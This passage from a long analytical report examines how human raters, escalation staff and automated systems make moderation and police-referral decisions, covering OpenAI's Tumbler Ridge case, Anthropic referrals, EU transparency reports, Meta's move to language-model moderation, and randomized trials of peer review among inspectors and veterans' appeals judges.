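Google's spokesperson told Engadget that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood and could still give useful feedback on things like formatting. This fairly describes the written rule. But a super rater on the West Coast told Bansal in 2025 that he had recently received questions on astrophysics and math, with instructions to check for accuracy, even though he knew nothing about either subject. If he described the instructions correctly, someone between Google and the rater was enforcing a stricter rule than the company had announced.

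The union's survey suggests that he was not alone. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's headline figure is that 87 percent of respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, but this includes people who said it happened only "sometimes", which could mean once a month. Forty-six percent reported it several times a week or more.

Google's broader reply, in both 2024 and 2025, was that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms and are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian. Ratings could still have an indirect effect, because a company that measures two versions of a product will usually release the one that scores better. Kirn Gill, a search rater at Telus, described comparing the results of two versions of Google's search algorithm side by side. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports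 that about 16,000 contract raters produce data that Google uses to test and train its search rankings. Search and Gemini are different products, but if Google chooses between versions of Gemini in a similar way, hurried raters who favor neat formatting could influence which version the public gets.

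## When escalation staff decide whether to call the police

Outsiders rarely learn how escalation staff reach their decisions. The main exception is the Tumbler Ridge case, in which a mass shooting and 41 lawsuits made part of the process public.

### From the flag to the shooting

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old in British Columbia, described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, people reviewed it, and the company banned it without telling the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI did not notice. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself.

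Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the flag and the ban about ten days later. In *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) spokesman confirmed that the company had contacted the force after the shooting. OpenAI said it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities in 2025.

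O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that the reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the usage policies and whether it warranted a police referral. She said that it did break the policies, but that the company, based on what it could see at the time, "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. She did not mention any disagreement among the staff.

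Two articles summarizing the same Wall Street Journal report differ on who at OpenAI decided not to contact the police. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw them as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, but management declined. According to *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the dozen staff debated a referral and decided against it themselves.

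The lawsuits make stronger claims. One alleged that 12 monitoring staff judged the conversations a serious threat and that the company's leaders rejected their recommendation to notify the police, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that by November 2026 the plaintiffs were referring to two employees who had reviewed the account and recommended a referral. Both numbers could be right if two people examined the account closely and a dozen discussed it. But the case was much clearer if all 12 saw a serious threat than if only two people in a divided group did.

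Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 also named the people who had supposedly overruled the investigators. Bond (2026) describes the allegations for NPR in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The complaints allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which Chris Lehane leads and which handles public relations, overruled it. One complaint claims "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The legal phrase means that the plaintiffs believe the claim but don't know it first-hand.

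Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. In the remarks NPR published, he did not say whether the investigators had recommended a referral or who made the final decision.

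| | OpenAI | The Wall Street Journal, as relayed | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who considered the case | Human reviewers, after an automated flag | About a dozen employees | 12 staff in one suit, two reviewers in later filings |
| What they concluded | No credible and imminent planning | Some saw a warning of real violence | A credible threat to real people |
| Who decided against a referral | Not Lehane | Management in one summary, the staff in another | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
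| Why | The account did not meet the threshold | The company said it did not meet the threshold | Concern for the company's image |

No court has yet decided which account is right, and OpenAI has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all the suits. On December 3, 2026, the judge ordered that the chat logs be released on December 8, except for exchanges about making weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Only messages from before the ban are relevant to the June 2025 decision, because the reviewers never saw the second account. The logs will help readers judge how alarming those messages were. Finding out who made the decision would take internal records or testimony.

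### What "credible and imminent" left open

OpenAI has worded its threshold for police referrals in several ways. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", whereas O'Leary wrote of credible and imminent planning. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes a policy statement from later in 2025 that refers to "an imminent threat".

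These differences could change a decision. Someone who describes shootings for days without naming a place or date may well be a risk, but a reviewer looking for planning could reasonably find none. Similarly, if "imminent" means within days, the threat in June 2025 may not have been imminent, since the shooting came eight months later. A reviewer could have correctly judged that Van Rootselaar was dangerous but not about to attack, and the policy would still have ruled out a referral. In that case, the staff followed the written policy, and the policy was at fault. If the messages did contain credible plans for an imminent attack, someone departed from the policy.

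OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary wrote that the company had worked with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts to refine its criteria. A user can now meet them without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack, if "there may be potential risk of imminent violence". This wording is so broad that a reviewer could apply it to almost anyone who writes angrily about another person. The structured criteria OpenAI uses in its deeper investigations may narrow it, but the company's post on community safety mentions them without listing them.

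O'Leary also wrote that under the new protocol the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. This is plausible, but anyone applying the new criteria to that account already knows what happened. A fairer test would be to disguise the account's conversations, mix them with others that staff had debated, and see how many reviewers picked them out for referral.

The work with experts had begun "several months" before the letter, so at least part of the revision probably came before the shooting. O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts banned under the older criteria. If OpenAI had rechecked its earlier bans for violence, it might have found this account in time. That would have meant rereading old cases while new ones kept arriving, which an overloaded team is unlikely to do unless told to.

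The ban may also have made it easier not to call the police. Staff who disagreed about a referral could agree that the account broke the rules, and closing it would have felt like doing something. But banning a user doesn't alert anyone near them to the danger, and it left OpenAI knowing less about Van Rootselaar once she returned under another account. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. This gives staff an option short of calling the police, but only when the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked.

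In 2025, some of the public pressure was against referrals. When OpenAI disclosed that it might pass conversations to the police, Futurism reported angry reactions from users and noted that Altman had called for chats to have the privacy people expect from a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the school, now uses the comparison with therapists to argue in favor of referrals. California requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a psychotherapist's for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

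David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. If the law set that threshold, companies would no longer choose it themselves, but their reviewers would still have to decide whether a particular conversation met it.

### Referrals in 2026

According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had described to ChatGPT plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. He first wrote about their breakup in March 2026, and later wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office. An officer who read them found signs of rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The woman had also kept screenshots of his harassment, so the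 police had evidence besides the chats.

He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. He received eight years of probation, with no prison time and no felony conviction on his record. The referral may have saved the woman's life, although nobody can know whether he would have acted. The case is weak evidence about the looser criteria, because he named a target and a deadline, which would probably have met a strict rule too.

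A Brazilian case is more disputed. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation.

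The Florida officer also received only the user's messages. OpenAI's reviewers can read ChatGPT's replies, which may show whether it had been helping with a story or had encouraged a real plan. Police who don't see the replies may have to rely on the judgment of the reviewer who referred the case.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also referred users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases, using news reports based on a police report and an arrest report. In one, a user said on a Friday afternoon in August 2026 that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The user told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and as of early September the police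 had not arrested him.

About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

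Both users had stated a target and a means, so Anthropic's staff could justify these referrals even under a strict rule. Yet both users denied that they had meant it, which shows why an explicit threat is not always credible. The San Francisco referral came more than three days after the message. A company spokesperson said the process had worked as intended, but three days is a long time if the threat was imminent. Brinsa points out that Anthropic publishes no threshold or time limit against which to judge the delay. The San Francisco threat was also against the staff's own colleagues, which might make a reviewer quicker to call the police than a threat to strangers would.

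OpenAI said in a post on October 30, 2026, that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the post did not break the figure down by place or outcome or compare it with an earlier quarter. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, governments made 794 requests for user data in the first half of 2026, or about 400 per quarter. If referrals in the third quarter were typical, OpenAI made about half as many referrals to the police as it received government requests for data.

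The same page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation in those six months, or about 700 a day, compared with just over two referrals a day for violence. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, and software can recognize known images. Deciding whether a threat of violence is serious usually takes human judgment. The gap shows how different the numbers can be when the law requires a report and the evidence is easier to recognize. It therefore doesn't show that OpenAI is too reluctant to refer violent users.

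OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of bans. OpenAI loosened its criteria before July, so even a full count for those months could not show how much the change increased referrals. It also could not separate the effect of the new criteria from the effect of reviewers' fear of missing another attacker.

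### What a looser threshold costs

Even careful reviewers will mostly refer people who would never have attacked anyone, because attackers are rare. In an invented example, staff review 100,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 20 belong to people who will attack someone unless the police intervene. Under a strict rule, which requires a stated target, means and time, staff refer 8 of the 20 attackers and 0.1 percent of everyone else, or about 100 people. Under a looser rule, they refer 16 attackers and 1 percent of everyone else, or about 1,000 people.

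| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred | 8 | 16 |
| Attackers missed | 12 | 4 |
| Other people referred | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of referrals that concern an attacker | 7.4% | 1.6% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. If *b* is the share of reviewed accounts that belong to attackers, *s* is the share of attackers whom staff refer, and *f* is the share of other people whom they refer, then

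share of referrals that concern an attacker = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With the looser rule, *b* is 0.0002, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.01. The staff correctly decide not to refer 99 percent of the people who are not attackers, but over 98 percent of the referrals they make are still about people who are not attackers.

Under the looser rule, staff refer eight more attackers and 900 more people who would not have attacked, or roughly 110 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that tradeoff if a false report meant a short visit from a polite officer. It looks worse if some of those people spend weeks in jail, or if a police visit frightens someone who is already in crisis. But some of the 900 may be stalking or threatening someone, as the Florida man was, so a referral can help even if they would not have killed anyone. Choosing a threshold means weighing these harms against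 each other, and expertise in assessing threats can inform that choice but not settle it.

The result also depends on the software that selects accounts for review. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated detection. Suppose the company lowers them and doubles the number of flagged accounts to 200,000, but the new accounts include only two more attackers. Under the looser rule, staff would then refer about 18 of the 22 attackers and 2,000 other people. Unless the company hired more reviewers, staff would have half as much time for each account and might make mistakes more often.

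In this example, the Tumbler Ridge shooting could be one of the 12 attacks missed under the strict rule, even if every reviewer applied that rule perfectly. The public hears about missed attackers when people die and about successful referrals when the police make an arrest, but not about the nearly 99,900 people whom staff rightly left alone. A case that became known because it ended in a shooting therefore can't show how often reviewers make mistakes or whether they systematically depart from the written policy. Estimating either would require a random sample of reviewed accounts, including dismissed ones, judged by people who don't know what the users did next.

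### Who held the discretion

Lipsky expected overloaded frontline workers to decide for themselves what vague rules meant. The rule in this case was vague, but there is little sign that the staff were overloaded. No published report attributes the decision to a lack of time, and about a dozen people apparently discussed a single user's account. They may have been neglecting other cases while they did so, but this one seems to have received more attention than almost any post or preference label gets.

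It is also disputed whether frontline workers made the decision. If the reviewers concluded that the account did not meet the threshold, they used their discretion much as Lipsky's caseworkers did. If the reviewers, who had read the conversations, recommended a referral and managers refused, then the managers decided the outcome. Later critics accused Lipsky of overlooking this kind of managerial discretion.

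Disputes like this one can arise only when someone escalates a case. If the first reviewer dismisses a flag, managers may never hear about the conversation. Frontline staff could therefore make the final decision in thousands of dismissed cases, even if executives decide the few that reach them. A lawsuit about one contested referral reveals very little about those dismissals.

The right remedy depends on which account is true. If managers overruled a sound warning, letting reviewers report threats without a manager's approval might have changed the outcome, but better training or a lighter caseload would not have. If reviewers correctly applied a threshold that was too strict, being able to bypass managers would have made no difference, because the reviewers would have found nothing to report.

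## Platform records and the move to automated review

OpenAI doesn't publish how many alerts its escalation staff dismiss. Large social media platforms have to disclose much more about moderation, at least in the European Union, including how many decisions they make and their own estimates of how often their automated systems make mistakes. On some platforms, automated reviewers (classifiers or language models that apply the policy in place of a person) now make most removals.

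### What European law makes public

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content has to send the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the Commission collects these statements in a public database. The largest platforms also have to publish a report at least every six months, covering the accuracy of their automated systems and the languages their moderators speak. The Commission standardized the format from July 2025, and platforms published the first reports in the new format in February 2026.

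A post that a moderator wrongly leaves up generates no statement of reasons, so the database can show when moderators are too strict but not when they are too lenient. The database doesn't cover raters because they don't restrict anyone's content.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first standardized reports from eight platforms. The table shows how many statements four of them filed in the second half of 2025 and how they rated their own automated systems. Accuracy is the share of all judgments that were right. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software caught.

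| Platform | Statements of reasons | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 53 million | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 169 million | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (ratings exclude ads) | 52 million, mostly about ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported perfect accuracy even though its software missed almost half of the violations. This is possible because most posts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules. Software with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 harmless posts. It would classify about 99.95 percent of all posts correctly, which rounds to 100 percent. Software that never flagged anything would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

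TikTok's accuracy was lower although its software caught a much larger share of violations. If its three figures come from a single test, about 96 percent of the items in it must have broken the rules. For Facebook, the share can't have been more than about 1 percent. The two companies apparently tested very different mixtures of content, so nobody can use their accuracy figures to rank them.

Other figures are harder to explain. Snapchat reported 84 percent accuracy, 94 percent precision and 95 percent recall, but a single test with that precision and recall would have an accuracy of at least 88 percent. The recall YouTube reported would mean that its software misses more than 998 of every 1,000 violations, so the company may have measured something else.

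The records are also inconsistent about whether a person or a machine made the decision. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, but marked no statement of reasons as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because X made the decisions on the day users posted the content. A researcher who used the database to compare human and automated decisions could therefore be comparing mislabelled groups.

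### Moderators and their languages

Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish in 2024. The newer reports give staff numbers by language, but one person can be counted under several languages. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, with 4 percent working only in English. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without assigning them to any language. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

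Error rates are more useful when broken down by language, because software may work well in English and badly in Estonian. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages and X gave them for seven, while TikTok and YouTube reported by country. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch and French, so poor performance in one language might not show.

None of these reports shows how many cases a moderator has to decide. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review, which leaves about 6.1 million removed after human review. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) reports 3,738 moderators, so each would have removed about 63 uploads a week on average. That figure isn't comparable with FanBase's target of 500 reports a week, because it leaves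 out every upload that a moderator checked and left up. Testing Lipsky's theory on these platforms would require the number of reviews and the time each one took.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Users who lose an appeal to the platform, or who want an outside opinion, can take some disputes to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to Euronews (2026). It reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70 percent. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* gives an overturn rate of 52 percent for resolved disputes across such bodies.

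These figures don't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong, because people choose which decisions to dispute. Someone who knows that a post broke the rules has less reason to appeal than someone who thinks the platform made a mistake. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and *b* the share of right decisions that they appeal. If the appeal body always finds the right answer, then

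reversal rate = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

The table applies this formula to three invented platforms.

| Decisions that were wrong | Wrong decisions appealed | Right decisions appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 1% | 29% |
| 2% | 20% | 0.1% | 80% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 18% |

The first two platforms make the same number of mistakes, but their reversal rates differ widely. The third makes five times as many and has the lowest reversal rate. A platform could raise its reversal rate by making its appeal form longer, if the longer form discouraged people with weak cases more than people with strong ones.

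A random sample of decisions avoids this problem. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company has people judge again a sample of the content it acted against. Sometimes two people judge the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026. If the 91 percent figure also applied to Facebook's 184 million European statements from the previous half-year, about 16.6 million of those decisions would have been wrong.

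Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) used a more flattering measure of the company's mistakes, reporting that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That can be true even if a much larger share of removals are wrong. If a platform removes 50 of every 10,000 posts and 9 percent of those removals are wrong, it has wrongly removed only about 0.05 percent of all posts. A user whose post was removed would probably care more about the 9 percent.

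TikTok's best-known figure also measures precision. Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of TikTok's automated decisions in the second half of 2025. At that rate, about 2.3 million of its automated removals in the following six months would have been wrong. Neither company's precision figure counts the violations its reviewers missed.

### Where discretion goes when software decides

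In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that automation moves discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the system. They studied agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once assessed individual files, but computers began to guide their decisions and eventually made the routine ones without them. A camera could photograph a speeding car and software could issue the fine, so the people who turned the law into code made the important choices.

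Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) similarly describes expert teams setting the policies, training the models and checking their performance. A designer's mistake can then affect far more posts than one moderator's. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of harmless posts that Meta's systems wrongly acted against.

In *Street-Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) focus more on what is lost when decisions are automated. They argue that a person who meets an unfamiliar case can rethink what a rule is for before deciding, whereas an algorithm applies the decision boundary it learned in training, and its designers can correct it only after it has decided.

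Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. Mothers protested in 2008 when the company removed photographs of them breastfeeding, and Facebook made an exception. Its moderation team then had to decide whether the exception covered a photograph if the baby wasn't eating, or if an older child was at the breast. The team debated what the exception was meant to protect. A classifier trained to find nudity would have removed some of these photographs.

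This was a fair criticism of the classifiers of 2019, but it fits language models less well. A language model can read the policy together with the post and write out reasons for and against removal before answering. However, it won't normally apply its conclusion to the next post unless someone changes its instructions or retrains it, whereas a moderation team can agree on an answer and use it the same day.

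The comparison also depends on how much time the reviewer has. A moderator with 19 seconds per item, like those interviewed in India, can't do much rethinking either. Alkhatib and Bernstein's argument is strongest when the alternative to software is an experienced team with time to talk.

In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (2020), Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues object that this theory mainly covers full automation, whereas people and algorithms usually work together. They draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French industrial monopoly, where strict rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers knew how to repair the machines, so they could influence how and when the factory restarted. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that discretion is similarly concentrated wherever the outcome of an automated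 process is still uncertain.

On a platform, those places include difficult appeals and checks on whether the software was right. The reviewers who do these checks can affect the platform's official figures. Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that included nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and workflows, which affected how they labelled the samples. By Meta's account, then, these changes raised the estimate by about half, even if users were posting the same things as before.

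Pääkkönen and colleagues' account is compatible with that of Bovens and Zouridis, since designers and checkers can both hold discretion. But machine learning adds a third group, the people whose past decisions train the model. Meta trains its new moderation models on human reviewers' decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. If hurried moderators used to let long videos pass, a model trained on their decisions may do the same, even though it has no queue to get through. The moderators' discretion would then still affect decisions after they had left. Testing the model against more decisions from the same queue probably wouldn't reveal the habit.

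### What Meta's comparison measures

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The Decoder reports that language models have already replaced roughly half of human review requests, and that Meta plans to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year.

Meta told the Guardian that in the latest tests its newer systems made, on average, 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more actual violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes the full statement in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The first figure covers mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which probably means wrongful removals.

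Both figures are relative, so their importance depends on how well people did. Suppose human reviewers find 1,000 violations in a set of posts and remove 100 harmless ones. The new system would find 1,100 violations and remove 87 harmless posts. The share of removals that were correct would rise from 90.9 to 92.7 percent. That is a useful improvement, especially if the system is cheaper, but about 7 percent of removals would still be wrong.

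The statement doesn't specify which people the systems were compared with. On its page about the transition, Meta says it compares its models with its most experienced reviewers before using them, which would be a demanding test. Contractors who have only a few seconds for each post would be easier to beat. The statement also doesn't explain who decided the right answers. If those people all misread the policy in the same way, a model that made the same mistake would score well.

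Employees gave the Guardian a much worse account, which Harrison Dupré summarizes. They said the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed.

These employees may be right about the languages they know even if Meta's average is also right. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes in 10 percent of decisions in every language, while the new system makes mistakes in 8 percent of decisions in widely spoken languages and 15 percent in the rest. If widely spoken languages account for nine-tenths of decisions, the system's overall error rate is 8.7 percent, which is 13 percent lower than the human rate, but users of the other languages face 50 percent more mistakes than before.

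Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, up from about 80 languages before. Coverage doesn't show how well a system works in each language, and the company could settle much of this dispute by publishing the comparison for each language. Employees hear about a decision mainly when somebody complains, so their impressions are better evidence that certain mistakes occur than that mistakes have become more common.

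Results also seem to vary by policy. In early tests, Meta's systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If the later average of 13 percent includes gains like that, the systems must have done less well on other policies, and may have done worse than people on some of them.

### Fewer moderators and harder cases

TikTok has 3,738 European moderators, about 41 percent fewer than the 6,354 it reported for the first half of 2024. It added 64 in the first half of 2026, so the decline may have stopped. A smaller team isn't necessarily overloaded, because automated reviewers do work that people would otherwise do. Whether it is overloaded depends on which cases the software handles.

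Software usually takes over the cases that are quick to decide. Meta wants its AI to handle repetitive reviews of graphic content, while people make the most complex decisions. Suppose a FanBase moderator spends 40 hours a week deciding 400 easy reports, such as reports of gore, at one minute each and 100 hard ones, such as reports of extremism, at 20 minutes each. If software takes over all the easy reports, it removes 80 percent of the moderator's cases but only about 17 percent of the working time.

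A company that looked at the number of cases might then dismiss half its moderators. Each remaining moderator would have 200 hard reports a week, which would take 67 hours to decide properly. To finish in 40 hours, they would have to cut the time per report from 20 minutes to 12. Automation can therefore increase the pressure Lipsky described while greatly reducing the number of cases people decide.

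Automated review also changes what the remaining moderators practice. Someone who sees only disputed cases may lose a sense of what ordinary posts look like, and a company that stops hiring beginners will eventually have fewer experienced reviewers to test its models against. Neither Meta nor TikTok has shown that this is happening, but Meta's testing method depends on having experienced reviewers.

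### Rules that nobody wrote

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule sets a fixed boundary, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves the boundary to whoever applies it. A standard therefore gives more power than a rule does to the people who enforce it, and less to the people who write it.

In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue that Facebook's hate speech policy became more rule-like over the years while its enforcement became less so. They describe language models as applying "rules by the millions", vast numbers of tiny rules that adapt to particular contexts. For example, the written policy might ban comparing an ethnic group to insects, but a model might remove the comparison in an insult, keep it in a news report, and treat a song lyric differently depending on who seems to be quoting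 it. Users who read the policy could still be unable to predict the result.

Lipsky made a similar point about welfare law. If Keydar and colleagues are right, replacing moderators with language models won't remove discretion from enforcement, even if every post goes through the same model. Buyl and colleagues found that language models ranked principles differently from raters and from one another, which also suggests that discretion would remain.

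The argument is mainly conceptual. Keydar and colleagues infer the tiny rules from how language models work in general, and don't show that Meta's models decide less predictably than its moderators did. A moderator may also treat a lyric and an insult differently without being able to explain the boundary. But a company can give software a thousand slightly different versions of the same post and see where the decision changes. A moderator reviewing them all would get tired or remember earlier answers.

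The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, proposed safeguards for automated enforcement before the company turned to language models. In 2021 it ruled on a Brazilian user's Instagram post showing symptoms of breast cancer. Software had removed the post for nudity, although the rules allowed nudity for this purpose. The Board recommended that Meta tell users when software has made a decision, let them appeal to a person, and continuously check a representative sample of automated removals.

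These safeguards suit language models at least as well as older classifiers, since people who can't predict a decision need an explanation and a way to contest it. Meta's precision measurements partly provide the sampling that the Board asked for. Its practice on appeals is less clear. Meta promises, on its page about the transition, that people will make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, found that users could often contest a wrongful ban only through more AI. A person may still decide the appeals that get past the software, but users it turns away would never reach that person.

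## Tests of ways to limit drift

An organization that suspects drift usually starts by having someone check its reviewers' work. Two studies of American agencies used random assignment to test whether checking changes decisions, and only one found that it did.

### Peer review and quality review

*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) describes a test of peer review among health inspectors in King County, Washington, who cover about 11,000 food businesses. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food program, randomly assigned half of the inspectors to spend one day a week with a colleague for 16 weeks. The two inspectors took turns leading inspections, scored violations separately and then compared scores. The other half kept working alone.

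The paired inspectors cited major violations differently in 60 percent of inspections, although they had seen the same kitchen. Ho mentions two Seattle inspectors who watched a restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether that broke the code. The peer review group met weekly to discuss the most confusing parts of the code, and the county developed standards for some of them.

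Peer review also raised the number of violations inspectors found when working alone, by 17 to 19 percent across more than 28,000 solo inspections by the two groups. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the gaps between inspectors narrowed, though large differences remained. An increase in citations doesn't necessarily mean that inspections became more accurate, and the trial can't separate the effect of the joint visits from that of the weekly meetings. The trial is still the strongest evidence that frontline workers can reduce each other's inconsistency.

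The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose roughly 90 judges decide disputes about veterans' benefits, tried a program that looks similar. For nearly 15 years, the board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions for "quality review" by a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo, and the judge could correct the draft before the board issued it. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases and found that the program had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

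The reviewers were much more forgiving than the court that hears appeals from the board. Ho and Marcus report in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth the court's rate in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court reversed them or sent them back about three-quarters of the time. The comparison on the same decisions is better evidence, because the three-quarters figure covers only decisions that veterans chose to appeal.

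The board had a reason to keep its reviews lenient, because it used them to calculate the accuracy rate of 91 to 95 percent that it reported to Congress, and stricter reviewers would have lowered that rate. In Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), David Ames, a co-author who used to run the review office, said that talented attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number". The board may not be unusual, since *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* found ambiguity about the purpose of quality assurance at three federal agencies.

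The rules also limited what a memo could do. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda 2023), testimony to Congress from its audit office, the GAO, reports that reviewers looked only for errors the board considered "undebatable". The chief and most of the team had to agree before anyone sent the judge a memo, which the judge could ignore. The King County pairs, by contrast, discussed any disagreement, including the debatable ones where discretion matters most, and inspectors could apply what they learned to the next kitchen.

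Time pressure may also have mattered. A veterans' judge decides 25 to 30 cases a week, or one every 80 to 96 minutes in a 40-hour week, and a typical case has thousands of pages of exhibits. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." A judge under that pressure has little time to rethink a draft.

The study of the board compared reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones. If the chance of review made judges more careful with every case, both groups would have improved equally, and the comparison would not have shown the improvement.

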